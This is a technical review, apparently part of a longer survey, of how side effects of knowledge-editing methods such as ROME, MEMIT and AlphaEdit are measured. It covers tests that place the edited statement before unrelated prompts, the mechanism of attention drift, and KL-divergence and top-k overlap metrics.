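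Counting passes and failures can also misidentify the harm an edit does. In an invented example, the prefix multiplies the probability of "English" by ten in every model and leaves "French" at 0.20. An unedited model that starts with "English" at 0.01 reaches 0.10 and passes. In another model, an edit has raised the starting value to 0.03. This model still passes without the prefix, but with it reaches 0.30 and fails. Copying is equally strong in both models. The edit's harm is a small general shift towards "English" that doesn't depend on mentioning Darrieux.

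Two further prefixes would help to separate these possibilities:

| Opening sentence | Names the edited subject | Contains the new object |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | no | no |
| Danielle Darrieux was an actress. | yes | no |
| The mother tongue of Meryl Streep is English. | no | yes |
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. | yes | yes |

The sentence that names only Darrieux is true and contains no answer to copy. If it made the edited model, but not the original, more likely to give "English" as Montesquieu's native language, then her name would be triggering the error. The Streep sentence would measure how readily the edited model copies from a sentence unrelated to the edit. It would be easy to add, because each CounterFact record already lists other subjects for whom the new object is the true answer, and Streep is on the list for Darrieux. CounterFact+ and EVOKE's Prefix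 Distraction use only the last of the four sentences.

The nearest existing test is Subject Specificity, another part of EVOKE. One edit changes the musician Spike Hughes's place of origin from London to Philadelphia, and the test prompt is "The profession of Spike Hughes is". After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 54% on such prompts, up from 0.6%, and preferred the correct answer on only 6.8% of them, down from 80.4%. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, got a similar result from a test of the same kind. So the subject's name can bring up the new object even when the new object isn't in the prompt. But these prompts are about the edited subject, so the test doesn't measure how much the name alone affects a question about someone else.

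### The distract-neighbour results of 2023

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, reused this construction and called it "distract neighbour". They built 804 test items from CounterFact and ran them on GPT-J. In one item, the edited statement "Windows 98 was a product of IBM" comes before the prompt "Windows Media Center, developed by". The table shows their results next to their locality scores on ordinary CounterFact prompts.

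| Editor | Locality, plain prompts | Distract neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| IKE | 35.57 | 66.04 |
| MEMIT | 97.17 | 60.47 |
| ROME | 93.61 | 50.35 |
| SERAC | 98.89 | 39.18 |
| MEND | 93.75 | 32.96 |
| T-Patcher | 8.37 | 17.56 |
| FT-L | 1.02 | 9.48 |

FT-L had the best score of any editor on CounterFact+ but comes last here, mainly because the label refers to a different method. Yao and colleagues always fine-tuned without a limit on the size of the weight changes, as they note in an appendix. That version had a locality of only 1.02 on plain prompts, so the prefix cannot explain its low score. EVOKE tested both versions on the same model and prefixed prompts, and fine-tuning scored 56.3% with the limit and 4.6% without it.

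The two studies also score locality differently. CounterFact+ checks whether the model gives the dataset's answer a higher probability than the new object. Yao and colleagues define locality as the share of prompts on which the edited model's prediction matches the original model's. If both models receive the prefix, as the formula implies, an unedited model scores 100 by definition, and an editing method loses no points for copying from the prefix when the original model does the same. Their table doesn't include the unedited model, so it can't confirm this.

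EVOKE's results suggest indirectly that ROME's distract-neighbour score of 50.35 is much the same result as its 0.33 on CounterFact+, measured against a baseline of 100 instead of 0.63. On EVOKE's prefixed prompts, unedited GPT-J scores 64.8%. ROME keeps 50% of that score, MEMIT 61% and fine-tuning without a limit 7%, close to their distract-neighbour scores of 50, 60 and 9. MEND fits less well, keeping 45% against a distract-neighbour score of 33. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the two scores count different things.

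SERAC and IKE both leave GPT-J's weights unchanged, so their scores help show what the test measures. SERAC keeps its edits in a separate memory. A classifier checks whether an input concerns a stored edit, and if so, a small second model answers. SERAC's locality falls from 98.89 to 39.18 with the prefix, presumably because the classifier recognises the edited statement and passes the whole prompt to the small model. A user would get a wrong answer even though GPT-J's own knowledge is undamaged.

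IKE edits only by prompting, placing the new fact and 32 worked examples before the question. It has the highest score in the table, yet about a third of the predictions still differ, so text alone can evidently change many answers. However, IKE is not a clean baseline, because some of its worked examples teach the model to leave unrelated answers unchanged.

Another column of the same table is hard to reconcile with the EVOKE results. On questions about other facts concerning the edited subject, Yao and colleagues report scores of 78.94 for ROME and 86.78 for MEMIT, and conclude that current editors do well here. Zhang and colleagues report 6.8% and 17.7% for nominally the same ability on the same model. Yao and colleagues used full questions written by GPT-4, such as which country Grant Hill represents in sport, whereas EVOKE uses unfinished statements. A full question may make the model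 more likely to give the right kind of answer. The scoring also differs. Whatever the cause, it is safer to compare results within either table than between the two.

The distract-neighbour figures also appear in a survey, *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The survey includes some original experiments, but it copies these figures from Yao and colleagues, renaming FT-L as "FT", so it adds no independent support for the ranking.

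### Later editors and models

Most editing papers from 2026 still leave out the prefix. Huang and colleagues call the plain comparison the "standard protocol", and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* also tests locality on neighbours alone. The prefixed test is still used mainly through EVOKE, which *REACT* (2025) uses to evaluate a new editor designed to reduce this kind of damage.

Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a remedy when they released EVOKE. Their method, Learn the Inference (LTI), adds to existing editors. While the editor computes its change, LTI pushes the edited model to process the edit prompt as the unedited model would if the new fact were in the prompt. Added to ROME on GPT-J, it raised the score on prefixed prompts from 32.6% to 49.7%, closing just over half the gap to the possible 64.8%. On plain neighbourhood prompts the score rose only from 79.6% to 81.9%,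 and success on paraphrases fell by three points. A researcher who ran only the standard tests might reasonably have decided that LTI was not worth using.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, ran Prefix Distraction on newer models and included the unedited baselines. The table below subtracts their reported failure rates from 100 to give neighbourhood scores. The GPT-J and Llama-2 rows come from Zhang and colleagues. Each cell gives the score without the prefix, then with it. The excess is in points, calculated as before.

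| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | ROME excess | MEMIT excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 84.3 → 64.8 | 79.6 → 32.6 | 82.1 → 39.3 | 28 | 23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.9 → 58.4 | 81.1 → 46.7 | 78.1 → 25.4 | 10 | 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8 → 70.1 | 80.6 → 63.0 | 78.9 → 47.3 | 4 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6 → 69.1 | 84.5 → 54.8 | 81.7 → 27.8 | 9 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 → 64.3 | 81.7 → 57.1 | 81.4 → 54.3 | 3 | 5 |

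The unedited newer models lose between 14 and 25 points, so they still copy, and the baseline is as necessary as it was in 2023. ROME's excess is far smaller than on GPT-J, so citing the 2023 result as a general fact about ROME overstates it. MEMIT now does worse than ROME on all four newer models, and by a wide margin on the two Llamas.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues left open whether the problem would disappear in very large models. The models here have between 6 and 9 billion parameters, so size can't explain much of the change. They also differ in architecture and training, and an editor's settings may suit one family better than another. MEMIT uses a learning rate of 0.5 to search for a new representation of the subject, and many later editors use the same setting. When Ye and colleagues lowered it to 0.01 on Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT alone did better than MEMIT with LTI on every measure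 they compared.

Adding the prefix tells us little more about editors that already fail the standard test. Ye and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline has an error rate between 92% and 98% on plain neighbourhood prompts across these three models, and MEND has an error rate of 84% on Qwen3.5-9B. The prefix is most useful for testing editors like ROME and MEMIT, which appear to do well without it.

AlphaEdit belongs in that group, but Ye and colleagues did not include it. These studies also do not run the prefixed test after thousands of successive edits, the setting in which most current papers report their results. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to write many facts at once. Larger batches slightly lowered the scores on most of EVOKE's side-effect tests.

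Edits to Qwen3.5-9B have side effects even though the excesses are small. On questions about other facts concerning the edited subject, the unedited model prefers the new object to the correct answer 6% of the time, compared with 67% after ROME edits and 75% after MEMIT edits. The edited subject's name still makes the model favour the new object, but on this model the error seldom spreads to a question about somebody else.

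## Why damage appears when the edited subject is mentioned

A ROME edit makes a large change at the edited subject's name and usually a very small one at other names. A neighbourhood prompt leaves the edited name out, so it tests only the small change. The large change follows from the formula for the edit, and measurements support the claim that the change at other names is usually very small.

### What the edit adds at each token

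All the models here are transformers, which hold one vector for each token and add to it layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. The MLP is a small network with two weight matrices, and ROME edits the second matrix, W, in one layer's MLP. Meng and colleagues call the vector that enters this matrix a key, k, and the output Wk a value. They treat the matrix as a memory in which a subject's key retrieves facts about it.

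ROME takes the key at the last token of the subject's name and averages it over several random openings to get k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new object. Finally, it replaces W with a matrix Ŵ that turns k\* into v\* and otherwise disturbs the memory as little as possible. If the columns of K are the keys already in use and the columns of V are their values, the task is to

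minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The original W is assumed to be the best fit without the constraint, so WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constraint adds a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, which gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is the covariance of the keys, up to scale. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys of ordinary Wikipedia tokens. For a token with any key k, the edit therefore changes the matrix's output by

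Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the full edit vector, the difference between the subject's old and new values. The second is a single number that measures how similar the token's key is to the subject's. C⁻¹ gives little weight to directions common in ordinary text, so two keys don't count as similar merely because they share those directions.

At the edited subject, k equals k\* and the ratio is 1, though in a real sentence it is only close to 1 because k\* is an average. The question that follows doesn't change this, because a token's vector in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it. The edit therefore acts in full on Darrieux even when the prompt goes on to ask about Montesquieu.

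Suppose the edit vector has a length of 10 and the ratio at Montesquieu's name is 0.02. Both numbers are only illustrative.

| Prompt | Change at "Darrieux" | Change at "Montesquieu" |
|---|---|---|
| The native language of Montesquieu is | (name absent) | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 |
| The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 |

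The added sentence brings in a change fifty times as large as the one that the plain prompt tests.

MEMIT follows almost the same rule, but allows a small error at k\* instead of requiring an exact match. For a single edit in one layer, this adds 1 to the ratio's denominator, so every token gets a little less of the vector, but the proportions between tokens stay the same. AlphaEdit's extra protection can shrink the change at Montesquieu, but no editor of this kind can remove the change at Darrieux without also removing the edit.

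### How similar the keys really are

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same ratio and measured it in several models. They calculated it for every pair of facts in a set of 128 CounterFact facts that all the models completed correctly. Most values were close to zero, and larger models had fewer exceptions. In the first layer of GPT-J, seven pairs had a ratio of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13.

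The facts included the native language of four Russian speakers. The ratio between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00, so an edit to one at this layer would affect the other just as much. The ratio was also 1.00 between Ilya Ulyanov and Nikolay Nekrasov, but no more than 0.07 between Mayakovsky and Nekrasov, although CounterFact could use either as a neighbour of the other.

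Hu and colleagues interpret the high values as a sign of closely related knowledge. But the two names in each pair end in the same letters or digits, which suggests a simpler explanation. Even "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" fit this pattern, with a ratio of 1.00. GPT-J's first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention step, so it receives no information about earlier tokens. Two names with the same last token should therefore have the same key.

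These values don't carry over directly to ROME, which usually edits GPT-J at layer 5, where keys also reflect the earlier parts of a name. Hu and colleagues found more overlap between keys in later layers. Still, the example of the Russian speakers shows that a shared native language doesn't by itself make two keys similar, so CounterFact's neighbours may be less exposed to an edit than its designers expected.

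### From the subject's name to the next answer

Wang and colleagues measured the damage on GPT-J with 1,683 facts, drawn equally from CounterFact and a dataset about popular Wikipedia subjects. They made one edit at a time and scored neighbourhood prompts with and without the edited statement in front of them. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested PMET, a variant of MEMIT that calculates its target differently. The excess drop is calculated as for CounterFact+.

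| | NS, plain prompt | NS, edited statement first | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 82.43 | 61.99 | |
| ROME | 79.45 | 30.42 | 28.6 |
| MEMIT | 81.42 | 38.00 | 23.0 |
| PMET | 81.49 | 39.79 | 21.3 |

The paper also gives a second pair of MEMIT scores, 82.52 and 30.55, but these are identical to its Llama 3 results and are probably a copying error. The 38.00 is also closer than the 30.55 to the 39.3 that Zhang and colleagues found on the same model.

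After a ROME edit, the new object had an average probability of 24.9% on the prompts with the statement in front, compared with 10.5% for the correct answer. The model computes its answer at the prompt's last token, the "is" after "Montesquieu", where the edit changes little. The damage must therefore reach that token from "Darrieux" through attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

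This is also how an unedited model recalls facts. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), the last token acts as a query for one relation, and attention extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Attention must therefore carry the damage from that vector to the last token. This doesn't show whether an edit also changes how much attention the subject gets, which Wang and colleagues studied in three experiments with ROME on GPT-J.

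They ran the edited model on the prompts and stored the outputs of its attention and MLP modules. Then they ran the original model on the same prompts, replacing the module outputs at one token in six neighbouring layers with the stored ones. If this makes the correct answer less likely, the stored outputs carry some of the damage.

The whole edit lowered the correct answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. MLP outputs from around the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59 points on their own. Attention outputs at the last token, in the middle and upper layers, lowered it by up to 3.74 points. These two effects add up to more than the total, presumably because the MLP and attention outputs are successive stages of one route.

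This experiment is causal, since it changes one component and measures the result. But an attention output depends on both the weight given to each earlier token and the content taken from it, and the edit might have changed only the content.

**Correlating attention with errors.** Each attention head in a transformer layer divides a total weight of 1 among the available tokens. Wang and colleagues call the change in these weights after an edit "attention drift". They compared this drift with the probability the model gave the new object on each prompt.

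| Measure | Correlation with the new object's probability |
|---|---|
| Change in attention over all tokens and heads | 0.49 |
| Largest change in a single head's attention to the edited subject, per layer | 0.55 |
| Largest change in a single head's attention to other tokens, per layer | 0.49 |
| Change in attention to the edited subject, summed over heads | 0.43 |
| Length of the edited vector | 0.01 |

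These results are only correlational. A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and the top four rows are too close to rank with much confidence. The last row is more informative. If drift were merely a sign of a larger edit, the length of the vector should also predict the error, but it doesn't in these results.

In this experiment, the researchers ran the edited model but gave ten consecutive layers the attention weights the original model had used on the same prompt. The content at the subject's token stayed edited. The correct answer became 28.6% more likely in relative terms, and the new object 54.0% less likely. Applied to the averages above, these changes would raise the correct answer's probability from 10.5% to about 13.4%, close to the unedited model's 13.8%, and lower the new object's from 24.9% to about 11.5%.

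This is the best evidence for attention drift, and it is causal. Restoring only the attention score between the prompt's last token and the last token of the edited name had nearly the same effect. But the new object would still be more likely than in an unedited model, which gave it a probability of 4.6% in Zhang and colleagues' similar test. So some of the damage remains even with normal attention, probably because the last token still picks up the edited content.

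### Why an edit attracts attention

ROME's search for v\* favours any vector that makes the model predict the new object on the edit prompt. A vector can do this by carrying the right content, or by drawing so much attention that little else affects the output. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "Danielle Darrieux is a" close to the original. Neither term measures the vector's effect on a later question about someone else.

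Zhang and colleagues also attribute the damage to this objective, which they say ties the prompt too directly to the new object. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may name Jobs when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. On such two-step questions, ROME edits raised the new object's average probability in GPT-J from 0.3% to 41%, although it was the wrong kind of answer.

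To see how far ROME relies on attention, Wang and colleagues made 100 edits to GPT-2 XL in which the search could optimise the content of the vector but not the attention weights. About half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 95%, and the team called these facts easy to edit. Many of the others gave it a very low probability. The table compares normal ROME with this restricted version, using the same pairwise scores as before.

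| Facts | Editor | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Neighbour, statement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | none | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy | ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy | restricted ROME | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard | none | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Hard | ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard | restricted ROME | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

The restriction prevented much of the damage for easy facts but lowered paraphrase scores by nine points. It also made more than a quarter of the edits fail for hard facts. The sample is small, but the results suggest that ROME often relies on extra attention to write facts that it could not otherwise write.

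Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that excess attention causes ROME and MEMIT edits to succeed and is not a side effect of them. To restore the old answers, they trained a mask that sets the same weights in the edited matrix to zero for every edit. On GPT-2 XL, setting 10% of the weights to zero reversed 82% of ROME edits that were not used to train the mask. When they applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

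So ROME depends heavily on a shared set of weights, but it is less clear that it depends on excess attention. In GPT-2 XL, the mask also removed the strong signal that the edited MLP itself produces, about 35 times the normal level, so attention may have weakened only because there was less signal to attend to. Holmov and colleagues also measured how much attention contributed to the answer, which again mixes attention weight with content. Wang and colleagues' easy facts show that some edits succeed without optimising attention, though their hard facts fit Holmov and colleagues' account better.

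### Penalising the change in attention

If excess attention causes much of the damage, limiting it should improve locality. Wang and colleagues' remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to the search for v\*:

v\* = argmin over z of [ L(z) + γ · L_SADR(z) ]

L is the editor's usual objective, z is a candidate value, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. L_SADR is the KL divergence between the attention weights before and after the edit, measured at the last token of the edit prompt. It covers only heads that give the subject more attention after the edit than any head in the same layer did before it. Penalising every head worked less well, so some changes in attention are evidently harmless or useful.

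They tested the penalty on five models. The table shows ROME's neighbourhood scores when the edited statement is placed before each test prompt, and the average probability the models assign to the new object when prompted with paraphrases of the edited fact.

| Model | NS, unedited | NS, ROME | NS, ROME with penalty | Probability on paraphrases, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 56.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 | 51.8% → 40.6% |
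| GPT-J (6B) | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 | 76.9% → 53.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 64.1% → 47.0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 62.6 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 64.2% → 53.4% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 | 74.7% → 59.1% |

The penalty closed about 40% to 60% of the gap to the unedited model. It had a similar effect on GPT-J across all of CounterFact, where the score rose from 29.4 to 48.6. The gains vary more with other editors. MEMIT's score rose from 35.8 to 55.4 on Llama 2, but only from 16.2 to 18.5 on GPT-NeoX.

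The penalty raised ROME's GPT-J score by 19 points when the statement came first, but by only 0.6 points on plain neighbourhood prompts. The standard test therefore misses most of the improvement, as it did with LTI.

For ROME, the probability of the new object on paraphrases fell by 11 to 23 points, so a user who asked about the edited fact in different words would probably get the new answer less often. Pass rates don't reflect the size of this drop because they use a pairwise score. Success on paraphrases fell by only 1.4 to 3.2 points, and success on the edit prompt fell by less than a quarter of a point on every model.

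A weaker edit would also do less damage, so Wang and colleagues checked whether the penalty did more than weaken ROME's edits. On 500 facts, they varied ROME's learning rate, number of search steps and existing KL term. None of these changes gave as good a trade-off between edit strength and locality as the penalty.

### Tasks unrelated to the edit

Wang and colleagues also report that edited models do worse on unrelated tasks when the prompt mentions the edited subject. They tested this by placing the edited statement before each question in PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense.

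The damage was clear on GPT-NeoX. With the statement in front, the unedited model scored 76.5%, while the edited models scored 72.8% after ROME edits and 64.7% after PMET edits. Without the statement, both edited models scored about 77%. Adding the penalty raised the scores with the statement in front to 75.9% for ROME and 71.6% for PMET.

On the other four models, no editor lowered the score by more than 1.2 points relative to the unedited model given the same preceding statement, and GPT-J scored slightly higher after ROME edits than before. The evidence for the general claim therefore comes mostly from one model. PIQA is also poorly suited to detecting this kind of error, because the model chooses between two ways of doing something and the new object is unlikely to be part of either. An edit could make "English" far more likely as the next word without changing which option the model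 chooses.

### Other editors and repeated edits

The experiments that traced the damage through attention used ROME, which edits the weights so that the change takes effect at the subject's last token. MEMIT and PMET work in much the same way. Other types of editor might not cause damage through the same mechanism.

Wang and colleagues tested the penalty on two of these methods, WISE and MEND, using GPT-J. When the edited statement came before the test prompt, the penalty raised WISE's neighbourhood score from 5.9 to 12.7 and MEND's from 5.4 to 7.4, still far below the unedited model's 62.0. MEND scored only 11.8 on prompts without that statement, so most of its damage doesn't depend on mentioning the subject.

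They also tested only single edits. The small ratios matter more when thousands of edits accumulate in one model. Hu and colleagues show that after n successive ROME edits in one layer, the total change at a token with key k is a sum:

total change = Σᵢ (ratio for edit i) × (edit vector i)

For example, 2,000 edits might have vectors of equal length and a ratio of 0.02 each. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, their sum after scaling by that ratio typically has a length of 0.02 × √2,000, or about 0.9 times a full edit vector. If they all point the same way, the sum is 40 times as long as a full edit vector. A neighbour can then change a lot even when the prompt contains no edited name. When Hu and colleagues kept editing GPT-J with ROME, the model's confidence in unrelated facts fell until it lost them.

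A plain neighbourhood prompt can reveal this accumulated damage. If the prompt also names one of the 2,000 edited subjects, that subject's full edit vector adds to the damage.

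## Comparing the whole output distribution before and after the edit

Most of the damage edits do to other facts involves words outside the pair compared by the neighbourhood score. *KLOD*, an August 2026 paper about an editor of the same name, reports results for 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A stripped-down version of the editor changed 98% of the model's top predictions on locality prompts, but only about a fifth of those changes were switches to the edit's new object.

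A test can cover the other changes by comparing the probability of every possible next token before and after the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues proposed measuring this difference with KL divergence in their 2023 paper, which also introduced CounterFact+.

### KL divergence and its direction

For a given prompt, let P(w) be the probability that the unedited model assigns to the next token w, and P\*(w) the probability that the edited model assigns to it. The divergence is

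KL = Σ P(w) × ln( P(w) / P\*(w) )

and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Each token contributes the logarithm of the factor by which its probability fell, weighted by its original probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit.

In the earlier four-word example, an edit moved 40% of the probability from "Lyon" to "Vatican", and neither the neighbourhood score nor the magnitude changed. KL divergence does register the shift:

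| Next word | Before | After | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Vatican | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.50) = −0.16 |
| Lyon | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.10) = 0.80 |
| Total | | | 0.64 nats |

Since e^0.64 is about 1.9, words drawn from the original model's distribution became 1.9 times less likely, on a geometric average.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and it is usually measured from the original distribution to the edited one. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" 95% and "Rome" 5%, and an edit makes them equally likely. The divergence is 0.49 nats. If the two words start equally likely and the edit leaves "Rome" at 5%, it is 0.83 nats. KL in this direction rises faster when an edit nearly eliminates a likely word than when it promotes an unlikely one. Promoting an unlikely word is typical of loud facts, where "Rome" turns up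 in answers that have nothing to do with Rome, so the usual direction gives this kind of damage a lower score than the reverse direction would.

KL divergence also doesn't use the dataset's answer, so leaving one of the model's old errors unchanged adds nothing to the score. The unedited model always scores exactly zero, so an edited model can't score better.

### Top-k overlap

Few readers have a feel for what 0.64 nats means. Liu, Xu and colleagues, whose audit of an unedited model exposed the weaknesses of the older scores, therefore pair KL with a percentage. If A is the set of the k likeliest next tokens before the edit and B the same set afterwards, then

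top-k overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

In the four-word example, the top word changes from "Lyon" to "Vatican", so the top-1 overlap is 0%. The top two words change from "Lyon" and "Paris" to "Vatican" and "Paris", so the top-2 overlap is 50%.

Top-k overlap is easy to read, but it ignores the probabilities and order of the tokens within the top k. If the top token drops from 90% to 40% and stays first, the top-1 overlap is still 100%, while KL is 0.55 nats, assuming the other tokens keep their relative proportions. With larger values of k, the measure can instead exaggerate small changes. If the tenth and eleventh most likely tokens swap places, the top-10 overlap falls by ten percentage points, even if both had a probability of one in a thousand. It falls by the same amount if the model's first choice drops out of the top ten.

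The two measures complement each other well enough that it makes sense to report both.

### KL on CounterFact+

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured KL on the same neighbourhood prompts as before, with and without the edited statement in front. These are the averages for GPT-J, in millionths:

| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 3.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 times |
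| ROME | 3.5 | 18 | 5 times |
| MEMIT | 0.92 | 9.9 | 11 times |

Both models receive the same prefix here, so copying common to both adds nothing to the divergence. With the neighbourhood score, a researcher has to subtract the unedited model's failures afterwards. The KL results therefore give cleaner support to the earlier finding that mentioning the edited subject brings out a much larger difference between the edited and unedited models, especially for ROME and MEMIT. They don't show whether the subject's name or stronger copying by the edited model causes the difference, since either would raise KL.

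The increases were even larger on GPT-2 XL, at 22 times for ROME and 31 times for MEMIT. The two measures also ranked the editors slightly differently. On prefixed prompts, FT-L's neighbourhood score was six points better than MEMIT's, but MEMIT had a slightly lower KL (9.0 against 9.5). On GPT-2 medium, FT-L had a KL of 14 with or without the prefix, which fits the earlier result that the standard test already detected most of its damage there.

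The absolute KL values are far too small to fit the paper's other results. With the prefix, the old object's average lead over the new one on GPT-J is 0.11 in the unedited model and −0.12 after a ROME edit. To change the lead by 0.23, an edit has to move at least 11.5% of the probability on average. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL, that shift requires at least 0.026 nats, over a thousand times the published 0.000018. The paper's formula, a plain sum over the vocabulary, can't produce such a small value, so the published values probably include a scaling factor that the paper doesn't mention. The study's public code, Apart Research's *Detecting Edit Failures in LLMs*, should allow someone to recompute them. A constant factor would leave the ratios in the table unchanged, but it would make the values impossible to compare with KL figures from other papers.

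### Varying the strength of MEMIT's protection

Liu, Xu and colleagues tested the locality measures themselves. They needed a series of edited models in which the amount of side damage rose in a known order, and MEMIT has a setting that should produce one. MEMIT looks for a weight change Δ that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the facts to be edited, with mᵢ as the desired output for each key kᵢ. The second covers a large sample of other keys kⱼ, whose outputs should stay the same. The preservation weight λ, usually 15,000, determines how much the second sum counts.

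The team made 2,000 MCF edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch, once for each of five values of λ from 150 to 1.5 million. They used a single batch because with a series of them, the keys would change between batches and make the effect of λ harder to isolate.

| Preservation weight λ | Old object likelier than new | KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 89.3% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
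| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| 15,000 | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% | 71.2% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% | 70.8% |

KL divergence rises 37-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the two-answer score stays between 87.1% and 89.7%. At the usual weight, the two-answer score falls by 1.6 points, which a paper that reported only this score could describe as negligible, but the most likely next token changes on nearly a quarter of the locality prompts.

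Liu, Xu and colleagues checked the order of the results with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. They based the reference ranking on the average size of Δkⱼ, the change in the matrix's output for keys whose output should have stayed the same. KL and all three overlap measures matched this ranking perfectly. The researchers conclude that the older scores correlate only weakly with it.

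That conclusion is too harsh for the two-answer comparison. Its τ of 0.87 means that 14 of the 15 pairs were in the right order. The exception was that the most lightly edited model scored above the unedited one. The score had a τ of 0.97 on GPT-2 XL and 1.00 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it also varied more on these models, with ranges of 9 and 17 points respectively. So the two-answer score tends to fall as damage increases, but on Llama 3 it falls too little to separate one editor from another.

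Token accuracy on ZsRE did much worse, because it moved in the wrong direction. It rose from 38.5% before editing to between 39.4% and 43.4% afterwards, even though KL rose from 0.046 at the heaviest weight to 1.032 at the lightest and top-1 overlap fell from 82.6% to 29.4%. The published τ for token accuracy is 0.60, but the paper reports absolute values, which leave out the direction of the relationship. Token accuracy tended to be higher in the models that had changed more.

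These tables don't report how many edits succeeded at each setting. A heavier preservation weight makes it harder to write the new facts, so some of the very low KL at 1.5 million may come from failed edits.

### Ten editors compared

Liu, Xu and colleagues then compared ten editors on the same model, with 2,000 joint edits per dataset. The table shows six of them. Of the other four, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT build on MEMIT and score almost the same as it does, while EMMET's KL is between those of MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

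| Editor | MCF: old likelier than new | MCF: KL | MCF: top-1 | ZsRE: token accuracy | ZsRE: KL | ZsRE: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.6 | 0 | 100 |
| WISE | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 1.75 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8 |
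| PMET | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 2.29 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 3.51 | 1.7 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT have similar scores on the older locality tests, with AlphaEdit half a point behind on MCF and two points ahead on ZsRE. But AlphaEdit's KL is about 50% higher on both datasets, and it keeps fewer of the model's top answers. MEMIT also has the lower KL on both datasets with GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5, although AlphaEdit makes more of the edits successfully on GPT-2 XL.

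Liu, Xu and colleagues say the extra change occurs because AlphaEdit protects preserved facts only approximately. But AlphaEdit's designers wanted to limit the damage that builds up over successive edits, and a single batch of 2,000 edits doesn't test that.

The clearest case of a misleading score is PMET on ZsRE. PMET raises token accuracy nine points above the unedited model's, yet the first token of the answer stays the same for only 13.1% of questions. AdaEdit also raises token accuracy while changing the first token for most questions. RLEdit, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes, changes the top token on 98% of questions but loses only two points of token accuracy.

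WISE appears to be the safest editor on MCF, with a top-1 overlap of 97.7%, because its edits had little effect. Only 18% of them succeeded, compared with 7.6% for a model without any edits. KL, like the neighbourhood score, should therefore be read alongside an efficacy score.

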